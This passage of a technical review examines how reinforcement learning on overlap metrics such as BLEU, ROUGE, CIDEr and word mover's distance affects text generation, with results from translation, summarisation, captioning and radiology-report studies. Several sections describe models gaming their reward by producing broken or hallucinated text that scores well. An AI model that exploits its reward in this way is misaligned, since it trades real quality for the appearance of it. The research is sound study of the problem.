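L_ml is the maximum-likelihood loss and γ sets the balance. The losses are mixed because a model can raise its ROUGE score without becoming more readable or relevant, whereas the likelihood loss favours natural word sequences. On news articles, likelihood training gave a ROUGE-1 score (single-word overlap) of 38.30, pure reinforcement learning 41.16 and the mixture 39.87. Human raters found the mixture's summaries more readable, despite its smaller gain in ROUGE. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* used a similar mixture, after training by likelihood until the model stopped improving.

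In the drug example, the likelihood term would partly offset the bad update, because it trains the model on the reference and so raises the probability of "not" after "the drug was". Whether that is enough depends on γ and on how often the model samples the false sentence.

The third safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For each word, the program subtracts this amount from the reward:

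β × log(p_new(word) / p_start(word))

The average of the logarithm over the model's own samples is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty. Generating a word that was very improbable before reinforcement learning incurs a large penalty, however much the word adds to the score.

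When Ramamurthy and colleagues removed the penalty in the film-review task, the sentiment score rose from 0.602 to 0.838, but perplexity also rose, from 33.8 to 41.9. They concluded that the models were gaming the reward. The choice of starting model also matters. The original language model did badly at two tasks, describing a table and writing a sentence from given words. When the penalty tied training to this model, the outputs repeated parts of the input. Using a model already trained on the task instead reduced the problem.

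GRPO normally puts the KL penalty directly in the loss. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) includes the penalty, while *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) leaves it out. Both papers reward answers that a program can check, which may make the penalty less necessary than it is with an overlap score.

The KL penalty protects fluency much better than meaning. Suppose the source says that a drug was not approved for children under twelve. "The drug was approved for children under twelve" is fluent English, and a translation model that sometimes drops a "not" may already give it a fair probability. Raising that probability further would add little to the penalty.

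### Does the reward drive the gains at all?

Choshen and colleagues questioned whether the reward is what improves translation models trained with reinforcement learning. A policy gradient can reinforce only the words the model samples, and a likelihood-trained model puts most of its probability on a few words in each context. Training may therefore make the most likely words still more likely, even when less likely words would be better. They call this the peakiness effect because the probability distribution becomes more peaked.

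This can happen even if every output gets the same reward. Suppose a word has a probability of 0.9 and the reward is always 1. Nine times out of ten, the model samples that word, and its raw score rises by 0.1 times the learning rate. Otherwise, the model samples another word, and the first word's raw score falls by 0.9 times the learning rate. These changes cancel on average, as the baseline calculation implies. But the model samples from any one context only a few times, so in most contexts the leading word's score only rises.

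Choshen and colleagues first tested this in a simulation with a vocabulary of 30,715 items and starting probabilities from a real translation model. The correct word got a reward of 2, the ten initially most probable words got 1, and all others got 0. After 100,000 updates, the correct word became the most probable only where it started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million updates. In the real translation model, the correct word was fourth or lower in about half of the contexts where it wasn't already first.

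They then trained a German-to-English system with REINFORCE. Its BLEU score rose from 30.31 to 30.73 with BLEU as the reward, and to 30.72 with a constant reward of 1. In the run with the BLEU reward, average entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82, meaning the distributions became more peaked. When they subtracted a baseline that made the expected reward zero, the model stopped learning, although a baseline should help.

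Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that the test had left the model too little to learn. They also translated from German to English, but started with two models. One had already learned from the TED talks they used for reinforcement learning. The other had learned from a general translation dataset and had to adapt to the talks. The table shows test scores with a beam of five, and how much the ten most probable words gained in probability in the model that had to adapt.

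| Training | BLEU, same data | BLEU, new domain | Rise in top-ten probability, new domain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.12 | 20.35 | – |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 | 48.5 |
| BLEU as reward | 34.24 | 22.62 | 44.1 |
| BLEU, rescaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5 | 34.30 | 23.50 | 43.5 |
| BLEU minus a running average | 34.40 | 24.53 | 44.9 |
| Minimum risk training, five samples | 34.68 | 27.08 | 44.6 |

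On familiar data, every method gained little, similar to the earlier study. In the new domain, BLEU rewards gave clear gains, but a constant reward lowered translation scores at the usual learning rate and added only 0.09 points at a tenth of that rate, even though it produced the most peaked distribution. Rewards that could be negative worked better than plain BLEU, presumably because they also make bad samples less probable.

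Kiegeland and Kreutzer also varied the sampling temperature, which controls how often the model picks less likely words. On familiar data, training raised the top-ten probability by 6% at a temperature of 1.2 and by 14% at 0.8, but the BLEU scores were almost the same. The higher temperature also moved more of the reference's words out of the lowest ranks. In the new domain, however, the lower temperature gave better BLEU scores.

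Their greedy-search results are further evidence against peakiness as the main explanation. Greedy search picks the most probable word at each step, so sharpening the distribution without changing the top words would leave the output the same. Yet greedy BLEU in the new domain rose from 19.74 to 24.31 with the running-average baseline, so training must have changed some of the top words.

Captioning results also show that the effect of training depends on which metric is used as the reward. Rennie and colleagues trained copies of one model on different metrics. Training on METEOR raised the METEOR score from 24.1 to 25.9 but lowered CIDEr from 90.9 to 80.5, whereas training on CIDEr raised CIDEr to 106.3.

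So the reward can drive the gains, at least when the model has room to improve. Choshen and colleagues' result still matters for small gains, because an increase of half a BLEU point after reinforcement learning is evidence that the model learned from the reward only if a constant-reward run fails to match it. Nobody has fully explained why a constant reward helped in their experiment but not on familiar data in Kiegeland and Kreutzer's. Later work has used similar controls, and *BLEUBERI* found no meaningful gain in instruction following from random rewards.

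## What happened to the text when models were trained on these scores?

Training on an overlap score usually raised that score, but its effect on the text varied. Some models began to write broken sentences, and others wrote fluently about things that weren't there. In one large comparison, readers noticed no difference. In another, two people preferred Shen and colleagues' minimum risk translations to the likelihood-trained ones about twice as often as the reverse. The effect seems to have depended on the quality of the starting model, the size of the gain in score, and any other constraints on the output.

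### Searching directly for high BLEU scores

The most extreme experiment involved no training. Smith and colleagues searched for the translations of 52 news documents with the highest BLEU scores that a statistical German-to-English system could reach. A program started from the system's ordinary translation of a document and tried random changes, such as swapping two phrases or translating one differently. It kept a change only if the document's BLEU score went up.

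After about 33 million attempts, the mean score had risen from 19.3 to 50.4. The researchers then compared the old and new versions of 100 sentences without knowing which was which. They preferred the original in 59 cases and the high-BLEU version in 23, and called the other 18 equal. The declines were often large, while most improvements were slight.

The reference translation of one sentence was "in this sense, the measures will partially undermine the american democratic system". The ordinary translation muddled what was undermining what, but a reader could work out the meaning. The search replaced it with "the democratic system in this sense, the measures partially undermine the american". BLEU rewards the long matching runs "in this sense, the measures" and "partially undermine the american", regardless of how they fit together.

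The search also made good translations worse. One German sentence mentions other types of cancer, and so did its ordinary translation, but the reference has only "a number of others". The search switched to the reference's wording and left the word "cancers" after the full stop.

Smith and colleagues used hill climbing with access to the reference, which is very different from reinforcement learning. A trained model has to translate new sentences without a reference, so it can't assemble its output from pieces of one. They also switched off the language model and the other components that normally keep such a system's output fluent. Their experiment shows that an ordinary system can produce high-scoring nonsense, but not that training would cause it to.

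Whether the search did harm depended on its starting point. When Smith and colleagues started from randomly chosen phrases instead, mean BLEU rose from 3.6 to 50.2. The resulting text was about as garbled as what the search had produced from decent translations, but if anything it was slightly better than the random phrases it replaced.

### Broken summaries, captions and questions

Some models trained with reinforcement learning also wrote broken text, although they had no reference to copy from.

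Paulus and colleagues compared three versions of their news summariser. The reward was ROUGE-L, which measures the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in the output and the reference, with gaps allowed. For 100 articles, five online raters graded each summary from 1 to 10 without knowing which model wrote it.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
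| Likelihood only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixture of the two | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The reward-only model had the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores but by far the least readable summaries, which tended to break down towards the end. Its summary of a Formula One report starts sensibly but then continues "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." This summary scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, while the likelihood-trained model's more readable one scored 41.6. When Paulus and colleagues tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

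The mixture's advantage over likelihood training is less certain than the reward-only model's drop in readability. *Improving Abstraction in Text Summarization* (Kryściński, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) later reported a rating study of the same size, with margins of error of about 0.16 to 0.19 for readability. With margins like these, the reward-only model's fall to 4.18 can't be chance, but the mixture's gain of 0.28 is near the limit of what such a study can detect.

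Kryściński and colleagues also found that ROUGE rewards encourage copying. They measured the share of a summary's 4-grams that did not appear in the article. In the version of their summariser that included a separate language model, adding a ROUGE reward to likelihood training raised ROUGE-1 from 39.4 to 41.1, but the share of new 4-grams fell from 33.6% to 26.3%. Without the language model, the share fell by only about one percentage point. About 80% of the 4-grams in human-written summaries are new. Copied sentences are usually readable, but a summariser that copies more does less of the rephrasing that this kind of system is meant to do.

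In captioning, much of the damage came from leaving the end-of-sentence marker out of the reward. Rennie and colleagues found that when the reward didn't count this marker as a word, fragments such as "with a" and "and a" dominated the gains in CIDEr, even with CIDEr-D, the version with protections against gaming. Many captions contain "with a" somewhere, so adding it to the end often produces another match. Counting the marker discourages this because reference captions don't end in "a".

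In *Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior*, Guo, Chang and colleagues (2018) found the same problem in a model trained on COCO, a standard collection of photographs with at least five human captions each. After CIDEr training, 46.4% of the model's captions ended in phrases like "with a" or "on a", whereas none did after likelihood training. "A man doing a trick on a skateboard on a" scored 146.5 on CIDEr, above the model's average of 101.8.

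Cutting off the broken endings lowered the average CIDEr score to 96.1. The likelihood-trained model had scored 89.8, so nearly half of the apparent gain came from the endings. The trimmed captions scored slightly lower on METEOR than the likelihood-trained model's captions, 23.9 against 24.2.

Guo and colleagues eliminated the broken endings by letting the model sample a word only if it completed a 3-gram or 4-gram that occurred at least five times in the training captions. For 200 images, volunteers compared captions from the 4-gram version with captions from a model given ordinary CIDEr training. They preferred the restricted model's caption 400 times and the unrestricted model's 251 times, and found no difference 349 times. The unrestricted model still had the higher CIDEr score, 105.7 to 102.0.

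*CIDEr-R* (dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2021) found a different fault when the descriptions were longer. Models trained on CIDEr-D satisfied the metric's length penalty by repeating the same word several times.

Results for question generation were more mixed. Kumar, Ramakrishnan and Li (2018), in *Putting the Horse Before the Cart*, trained models to write questions about short passages, combining likelihood training with various rewards. Three judges looked at 100 questions from each model and decided whether each one was grammatical, meaningful and relevant to the passage. The table gives the percentage of favourable answers for some of the models. AutoQG is an earlier system by the same group.

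| Model | BLEU-4 | Grammatical | Meaningful | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoQG | 12.68 | 51.5 | 48 | 48 |
| BLEU reward | 14.47 | 47.5 | 49 | 41.5 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 16.17 | 69.5 | 68 | 53 |
| BLEU and two added rewards | 15.04 | 82 | 75.3 | 78.3 |
| ROUGE-L and two added rewards | 16.48 | 79.3 | 72 | 67 |

The model trained with BLEU as its only reward beat AutoQG on BLEU, but judges found fewer of its questions grammatical or relevant. One question, about an earthquake in Sichuan, was "how much did it making for the earthquake of the economic?" Judges rated the model trained with ROUGE-L as its reward higher than AutoQG on every criterion.

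The largest improvement came from adding two rewards to BLEU. One counts the n-grams that the question shares with the source sentence. The other checks whether a separate question-answering model, given the question, produces the intended answer. Together they raised the share of grammatical questions from 47.5% to 82%, while BLEU-4 rose by only about half a point. Both added rewards also count matching n-grams, so the problem with BLEU here was probably less that it counts n-grams than that it compares the output with a single reference question.

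These ratings don't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Kumar and colleagues also gave their models new mechanisms for copying rare words and avoiding repetition, and the judges didn't rate a version with these mechanisms but no reward.

### Higher BLEU, unchanged ratings

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* reports the best-known case of a higher score without a visible improvement. The researchers compared English-to-French models trained on a mixture of likelihood and the GLEU reward with models trained on likelihood alone. They combined eight models of each kind and asked people fluent in both languages to rate 500 translations from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect).

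| Translation | BLEU | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Older phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural, likelihood only | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural, after reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human reference | – | 4.82 |

The paper offers three possible explanations. The sample of 500 may have been too small, the gain of 0.81 BLEU points may have been too slight for raters to notice, or BLEU may not match what people value in a translation.

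As a rough check, the table's other rows show that BLEU rose by 3.35 points and the rating by 0.59 from the phrase-based system to the first neural one. At that rate, the further 0.81-point rise in BLEU should have added about 0.14 to the rating, but the rating fell by 0.02. This is weak evidence for the third explanation, because the first comparison is between two different kinds of system and the paper gives no margin of error for the ratings.

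Some of the BLEU gain could also be achieved without reinforcement learning. With plain beam search, reinforcement learning raised BLEU on the development data from 30.3 to 32.0. But adjusting the search to favour suitably long translations that covered the whole source sentence had already raised the likelihood-trained model's score to 31.4, and the best score after reinforcement learning was 32.2. The model had apparently learned from the reward to avoid leaving things out, which is a real improvement, but adjusting the search achieved most of it.

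For English to German, reinforcement learning didn't even raise the test score, which went from 24.67 to 24.60 for single models. Google's researchers left it out of their experiments on the company's much larger production data because they doubted it improved the translations.

Shen and colleagues, translating from Chinese to English, got BLEU gains several times larger than Google's, and people did prefer the results. Google started from a stronger model, gained less and kept the likelihood loss, which left little room for its translations to get better or worse.

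### Fluent captions of things that aren't there

A reader can spot a broken sentence without seeing the picture, but needs the picture to notice that a well-written caption mentions a bench that isn't there. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, measured how often captions mention objects that aren't in the image. Their program looks for 80 kinds of object in a caption. It counts an object as invented if annotators didn't mark it in the image and none of the human captions mentions it.

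CIDEr can give a caption with an invented detail a higher score than an accurate one. For a picture of a woman talking on a phone, one model's caption falsely added that she was sitting on a bench, and it scored 0.87. Another model's caption mentioned only the woman and the phone, and it scored 0.54. The false caption came from a model trained on likelihood, so the example shows that CIDEr can reward invented details, but not that training on CIDEr produces them.

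To measure that effect, Rohrbach and colleagues compared five captioning models before and after CIDEr training.

| Model | CIDEr before | CIDEr after | Captions with invented objects before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 | 93.0 | 17.7 | 17.7 |
| FC | 95.8 | 103.9 | 15.4 | 14.4 |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 106.7 | 10.8 | 12.2 |
| TopDown | 107.6 | 117.2 | 8.4 | 13.6 |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 | 120.6 | 8.3 | 10.4 |

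CIDEr scores rose for all five models. Three of them invented objects more often, including TopDown, whose rate rose by more than half. The rate stayed level in one model and fell slightly in another.

The increase also depends on the search method used to generate captions. These figures come from beam search. With greedy search, the CIDEr-trained Att2In model mentioned objects that weren't in the image in only 10.8% of captions, while the likelihood-trained version did worse than it had with beam search, so the increase disappears for Att2In.

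*Let there be a clock on the beach* (2021) repeated the comparison without beam search. CIDEr training raised the share of captions with invented objects from 10.1% to 11.9% in one model and from 9.1% to 9.6% in another. The paper concludes that this kind of training makes models hallucinate more, but its other results are mixed. When the models also received a list of objects from a separate detector, the share fell from 6.4% to 5.9% in the first model and rose from 7.1% to 7.8% in the second. With a perfect list, the share fell in both models.

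A plausible explanation is that CIDEr rewards good guesses. If a model can't identify the object on a table, naming something that often appears on tables will sometimes match a reference, and a wrong guess lowers the score only slightly. A model that can identify what is in the picture has less need to guess.

Rohrbach and colleagues also tested a model trained to write captions that a second network couldn't distinguish from human ones. Its CIDEr score was 79.3, compared with 100.4 under likelihood training, but fewer of its captions contained invented objects (8.2% versus 10.7%). So CIDEr can fall when accuracy improves, as well as the reverse.

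Captioning experiments provide fairly good evidence that training on a metric can make fluent text less accurate, but poor evidence that it generally does. Models trained on likelihood also invent objects, and training on the reward leads to anything from slightly fewer invented objects to many more. The count of invented objects covers only 80 kinds of object, so it misses wrong colours, actions and numbers.

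### X-ray reports

The same kind of mistake matters more in a radiology report. Miura, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation*, trained models to describe chest X-rays. They used a program called CheXbert to detect which of five conditions, such as fluid around the lungs, each report described. The clinical F1 score combines precision, the share of conditions in the model's report that are also in the radiologist's, with recall, the share of conditions in the radiologist's report that are also in the model's.

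Miura and colleagues trained their models on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on unseen reports from that collection and on a second collection, Open-i. Adding a CIDEr reward had opposite effects on clinical accuracy in the two tests.

| Test set and training | BLEU-4 | CIDEr | Precision | Recall | Clinical F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, likelihood | 10.5 | 44.5 | 48.9 | 41.1 | 44.7 |
| MIMIC-CXR, with CIDEr reward | 13.3 | 67.0 | 50.0 | 51.3 | 50.6 |
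| Open-i, likelihood | 8.2 | 64.4 | 44.7 | 32.7 | 37.8 |
| Open-i, with CIDEr reward | 13.4 | 97.2 | 48.2 | 24.2 | 32.2 |

On Open-i, BLEU and CIDEr rose by more than half while the model went from missing about two thirds of the conditions to missing about three quarters. Most chest X-rays in that collection show none of the five conditions, so stock sentences about healthy lungs probably match many of the references. On MIMIC-CXR, however, the same reward improved the clinical score. These results come from one study with one automatic labeller, so they support the claim that overlap can rise while content gets worse, but not that this usually happens.

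The overlap scores of individual reports had almost no relation to their clinical accuracy. For one model's reports, the correlation was 0.09 for BLEU and 0.03 for CIDEr-D.

Miura and colleagues therefore tried rewards aimed at content. BERTScore compares words by their meaning in context, so synonyms can match. Using it as a reward raised clinical F1 to 54.9 on MIMIC-CXR and 47.2 on Open-i. Adding a reward for mentioning the same diseases and body parts as the reference raised F1 to 56.7 and 48.3. On MIMIC-CXR, the model trained with both rewards found 73% of the conditions, but more than half of those it reported were absent from the radiologist's report. A version that also checked for contradictions with the reference regained some precision but lost some recall.

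Two radiologists compared 100 reports from the BERTScore-trained model with reports from an earlier system, R2Gen. They found the new model's report closer to the reference in 36.5% of comparisons and R2Gen's in 12%, and saw no difference in the rest. The two systems also differed in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

Later researchers made clinical rewards more detailed. Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards*, used RadGraph, a collection of reports in which annotators had marked medical terms and the relations between them. A reward based on it improved measures of factual correctness by up to 25.3%. *EditGRPO* (2025) uses the sum of three clinical scores as its reward, including one based on RadGraph and one on CheXbert. All three are also among its four evaluation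 metrics, so, as with BLEU, some of its gains are on the same scores it was trained to raise.

Overlap rewards are still used in radiology report generation. *Precision Recall Controllable Radiology Report Generation* (2026) combines BLEU-4, METEOR and ROUGE-L with a clinical reward and the likelihood loss. *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) tested the effect of mixing overlap and clinical rewards. Training on clinical F1 alone gave an F1 of 0.514 and a BLEU-4 score of 0.046. Mixing in BLEU-2 from the start gave 0.510 and 0.081, and adding it only in a second phase gave 0.516 and 0.097. The paper describes the first mixture as a conflict between accuracy and style, but F1 fell by only 0.004, and it did not fall when BLEU-2 was added in the second phase.

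Clinical rewards can also produce broken text. *REVA-PO* (2026) found that a string of medical keywords could get a higher RadGraph score than a readable, more useful report. Training on RadGraph raised that score, but models trained on BLEU-4 did better on the other language and clinical metrics. According to the paper, this is because BLEU-4 rewards runs of consecutive words, which a list of keywords doesn't contain.

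## What does word mover's distance add to the reward, and did it help?

Clinical rewards such as RadGraph depend on annotated medical reports, and most kinds of text have nothing comparable. Some researchers therefore tried word mover's distance (WMD), a general-purpose measure of how much two texts differ in meaning. In 2019, two research groups with one member in common added it to their rewards. One group was training a model to rewrite sentences in a different style, and the other was training a model to write questions.

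### How the distance works

WMD relies on word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. *From Word Embeddings To Document Distances* (Kusner, Sun and colleagues, 2015) used embeddings from word2vec, a small neural network that learns to predict which words occur near a given word. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar numbers, so "Illinois" is closer to "Chicago" than "Japan" is.

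To compare two texts, the program first gives each word a weight equal to its share of the text. In a text of five different words, each has a weight of 1/5. The program measures how far apart two words are by the straight-line distance between their embeddings. It then finds the way to move all the weight from the first text's words to the second's that gives the smallest total of weight multiplied by distance. One word's weight can be split among several others.

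Let d(i) be the weight of word i in the first text, d′(j) the weight of word j in the second, and c(i, j) the distance between the two words. If T(i, j) is the amount of weight that moves from i to j, then:

WMD = the smallest possible value of Σ T(i, j) × c(i, j)

No T(i, j) may be negative, and there are two constraints:

Σ T(i, j) over all j = d(i), for every word i

Σ T(i, j) over all i = d′(j), for every word j

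The first constraint requires each word in the first text to send out exactly its own weight, and the second requires each word in the other text to receive exactly its own weight. Without the second, each word could send all its weight to the nearest word in the other text, so a text could match only part of the other. This is a standard transport problem, like finding the cheapest way to ship goods from several factories to several shops.

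Kusner and colleagues compare "The President greets the press in Chicago" with two sentences that share no 2-gram with it, so both would have a BLEU score of zero. By word mover's distance, "Obama speaks to the media in Illinois" is closer, at 1.07, than "The band gave a concert in Japan", at 1.63.

The computation takes time proportional to p³ log p, where p is the number of different words, so going from 10 words to 100 makes it about 2,000 times slower. This hardly matters for short questions but does for long documents, so Kusner and colleagues also give faster approximations. One drops either of the constraints, so each word is matched to its nearest counterpart.

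Word mover's distance was designed to find similar documents, and was tested by sorting texts into categories such as news topics, types of heart disease and the regions that recipes come from. It beat all seven alternatives on six of the eight collections. Most of these tasks only require recognising a text's subject, but a reward for translation or question writing also has to depend on what the text says about that subject.

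### The drug sentences again

Kusner and colleagues removed stop words (very common words such as "the" and "in") before computing the distance. Suppose the program removes "the", "was", "for", "under" and "to" from the drug sentences but keeps "not". The reference, "the drug was not approved for children under twelve", then becomes "drug", "not", "approved", "children" and "twelve". The correct paraphrase, "regulators refused to license the medicine for under-twelves", also has five words left, so each word in either sentence has a weight of 1/5.

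The following distances are invented for illustration:

| Pair of words | Invented distance |
|---|---|
| medicine – drug | 0.6 |
| authorised – approved | 0.6 |
| seven – twelve | 0.7 |
| license – approved | 0.8 |
| under-twelves – children | 0.8 |
| refused – not | 1.0 |
| any other two different words | 1.3 |

The value for unrelated words is realistic, since *Speeding up Word Mover's Distance and its variants* (Werner and Laber, 2019) found that most distances between words in Google's word2vec embeddings were around 1.2 to 1.4.

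In the paraphrase, "medicine" moves to "drug", "license" to "approved", "under-twelves" to "children" and "refused" to "not". "Regulators" has no counterpart, so it moves the full distance of 1.3 to "twelve". The total distance is (0.6 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 1.0 + 1.3) / 5 = 0.90.

The false sentence, "the drug was approved for children under twelve", has four words left, each with a weight of 1/4. Each of these words has a weight of only 1/5 in the reference, so 1/20 is left over from each. The leftover weight adds up to 1/5 and moves to "not", giving a distance of 1/5 × 1.3, or 0.26.

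The table adds the other outputs from the BLEU example, including the nonsense about giraffes. A smaller distance is better.

| Output | WMD, "not" kept | WMD, "not" removed | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| the drug was approved for children under twelve | 0.26 | 0 | 0.61 |
| the drug was not authorised for children under twelve | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| the medicine was not authorised for children under twelve | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
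| regulators refused to license the medicine for under-twelves | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0 |
| seven purple giraffes ate the piano for breakfast | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0 |

WMD improves on BLEU in two ways here. It gives the paraphrase some credit and scores it above the nonsense, which BLEU can't do even with smoothing. And as long as the program keeps "not", WMD penalises changing "approved" to "authorised" less than it penalises leaving out "not".

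But the false sentence is still much closer to the reference than the correct paraphrase is. Leaving out "not" carries about the same penalty as replacing two words with synonyms. The penalty is even smaller in a longer sentence, because each word has less weight. With 20 content words instead of five, it would be 0.065.

If the program removes "not" as a stop word, the false sentence becomes identical to the reference and gets a perfect distance of zero. Common stop-word lists include "not", which makes sense for sorting documents by topic, since an article about a drug's rejection belongs with articles about its approval.

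### Word order, opposites and rare names

WMD uses only the words and their frequencies, so it ignores word order. "The company sued the regulator" is at distance zero from "the regulator sued the company". BLEU does better on this pair, giving it a score of zero because the two sentences share no 3-gram.

Opposites are a problem because word2vec learns a word's embedding from the words around it. "Approved" and "rejected" both often appear after words like "committee" and before words like "proposal", so their embeddings tend to be close together. Replacing a word with its opposite may therefore increase WMD only slightly more than replacing it with a synonym. Numbers have the same problem. With the invented distances, changing "twelve" to "seven" in the reference increases WMD by 0.14, barely more than changing "approved" to "authorised".

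Kusner and colleagues also dropped any word that had no embedding. If a reference names a new drug and the output names a different one, and neither name has an embedding, the metric drops both and the mistake adds nothing to the distance.

Adding WMD to BLEU makes some sense because BLEU penalises wrong word order and WMD gives credit for different wording, but neither penalises a missing "not" very much.

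### Rewriting sentences in another style

*Reinforcement Learning Based Text Style Transfer without Parallel Training Corpus* (Gong, Bhat and colleagues, 2019) used word mover's distance to train models that change a sentence's style but keep its content. Some models switched restaurant reviews between negative and positive, and others switched posts from a question-and-answer site between informal and formal.

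The models learned without examples of the same sentence in both styles, so there was no reference to compare the output with. WMD compared it with the input sentence instead. The reward for a complete sentence was:

1.0 × style + 0.5 × (−WMD / length) + 0.5 × (log-probability / length)

The style score is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the output is in the target style. The log-probability from a language model serves as the measure of fluency. WMD has a minus sign because a larger distance is worse. Gong and colleagues chose the weights by rule of thumb.

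They also tried to reward each word separately. The program completes the sentence several times from the same beginning and averages the scores. In their illustration, three completions of "The" score 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, for an average of 0.4. A word's immediate reward is the change in this average when the word is added.

For reviews, it helps that opposites have similar embeddings. One model turned "I was very impressed with this location" into "I was very disappointed with this location", as the task requires. A distance that treated the two adjectives as far apart would have discouraged this change.

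Gong and colleagues compared their models with two existing systems. The cross-alignment model assumes that texts in both styles share the same underlying content, and the other system uses a separate decoder for each style. The table shows the length-adjusted WMD between input and output, where lower is better, and the share of outputs that a classifier assigned to the target style.

| Direction | Measure | Cross-alignment | Multiple decoders | Trained with WMD |
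|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative to positive | WMD / length | 1.29 | 1.41 | 1.32 |
| Negative to positive | Target style (%) | 83.6 | 98.8 | 98.0 |
| Positive to negative | WMD / length | 1.35 | 1.66 | 1.46 |
| Positive to negative | Target style (%) | 83.6 | 86.0 | 99.2 |
| Informal to formal | WMD / length | 1.21 | 1.51 | 0.94 |
| Informal to formal | Target style (%) | 55.8 | 43.5 | 60.1 |
| Formal to informal | WMD / length | 1.28 | 1.45 | 0.90 |
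| Formal to informal | Target style (%) | 95.6 | 99.8 | 98.2 |

On formality, the models trained with WMD stayed much closer to the input than the other systems. On reviews, the cross-alignment model stayed closest, although it wasn't trained with WMD. It also changed the style less often. Keeping content conflicts with changing style, since a model that copies its input keeps all the content but doesn't change the style. A separate content measure, also based on word embeddings, ranked the systems the same way. On a score that combines content and style, the models trained with WMD came first in all four directions.

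People also rated 100 outputs for each direction, with three judgments per sentence. On a scale from 1 to 6, average ratings were between 4.96 and 5.33 for keeping the content and between 5.21 and 5.61 for fluency. Judges thought the rewritten sentence fitted the target style better than the original in 83% to 91% of cases. These ratings are good, but they don't show an improvement over other models, because people rated only the new models' outputs.

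Some of the published examples keep the words better than the meaning. "Well that is just the way it is i guess" became "It is the way I think". "Just tell them, what are they gonna do, slap you?" became "You should tell them, they can not slap you", which turns a rhetorical question into a false reassurance. Two examples are too few to tell how often this happens. WMD would do little to prevent it, because most of the content words are the same or similar.

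Gong and colleagues didn't train a version without the WMD term. Their models differ from the other two systems in architecture, training method and reward, so any of these differences could explain the formality results.

### Writing questions

Chen, Wu and Zaki (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Graph-to-Sequence Model for Natural Question Generation*, took over the length-adjusted WMD from Gong and colleagues but used it differently. Their model reads a passage and an answer and writes a question that has that answer. The training data contain a reference question for each case, so both BLEU and WMD could compare the output with it. The reward was:

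BLEU-4 + 0.1 × (−WMD / length)

They added WMD to make up for BLEU's exact matching, and hoped that it would make the reward more effective and robust.

The model treats the passage as a graph, with words as nodes. In the "static" version, the links come from a grammatical analysis of each sentence. In the "dynamic" version, the model works out the links itself. Some versions also use BERT, a pretrained language model that represents each word according to its context. Chen and colleagues first trained the models by likelihood, then used self-critical training with 99% of the weight on the reinforcement learning loss and the rest on the likelihood loss.

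The data came from SQuAD, a collection of more than 100,000 questions that online workers wrote about Wikipedia articles. Reinforcement learning raised BLEU-4 in every version.

| Model | BLEU-4 before | BLEU-4 after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static graph, no BERT | 16.96 | 17.49 | 0.53 |
| Dynamic graph, no BERT | 16.81 | 17.18 | 0.37 |
| Static graph, BERT kept fixed | 17.86 | 18.20 | 0.34 |
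| Static graph, BERT also trained | 18.02 | 18.30 | 0.28 |
| Dynamic graph, BERT also trained | 17.56 | 18.06 | 0.50 |

The gains are consistent but small. For comparison, adding BERT to the static model raised the score by 1.06 points, and removing the part that matches the answer to the passage lowered it by 4.34. Choshen and colleagues got a similar gain in translation with a constant reward, so gains of this size don't prove that the model learned from BLEU, let alone from word mover's distance.

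BLEU-4 is also a poor test of the WMD term, which is meant to reward good questions that don't match the reference word for word. If WMD had worked as intended, BLEU-4 might have stayed level or fallen while the questions got better.

Human ratings could have shown whether word mover's distance helped, but Chen and colleagues used them to compare their own system with MPQG+R, an older model also trained with reinforcement learning. Five people rated 50 questions per system from 1 to 5.

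| Questions | Grammar | Meaning | Relevance to passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPQG+R | 4.34 | 4.01 | 3.21 |
| Static graph with BERT, after reinforcement learning | 4.41 | 4.31 | 3.79 |
| Reference questions | 4.74 | 4.74 | 4.25 |

The new model's advantage over MPQG+R is fairly large in relevance and negligible in grammar. But the two models differ in nearly everything, including BERT, the graph and the matching of answers to passages. A fair test of WMD would have needed ratings of the same model trained with the WMD weight set to zero.

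In one published example, the reference question is "how many schools and institutions does the church operate overseas?" Before reinforcement learning, the static model with BERT ended its question with "does the church have". After reinforcement learning, it ended with "does the church operate". The new verb matches the reference, so BLEU alone would have rewarded the change. Neither version includes "overseas", although the answer counts only the schools and institutions abroad.

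### How much the term weighs

Chen and colleagues' WMD term was probably too small to have much effect beside BLEU. If the word embeddings all have length 1, a question with no related words has a WMD of about 1.3. For a ten-word question, the term is then 0.1 × 1.3 / 10, or 0.013. This is roughly the largest difference WMD can make between two ten-word questions, while BLEU can range from 0 to 1.

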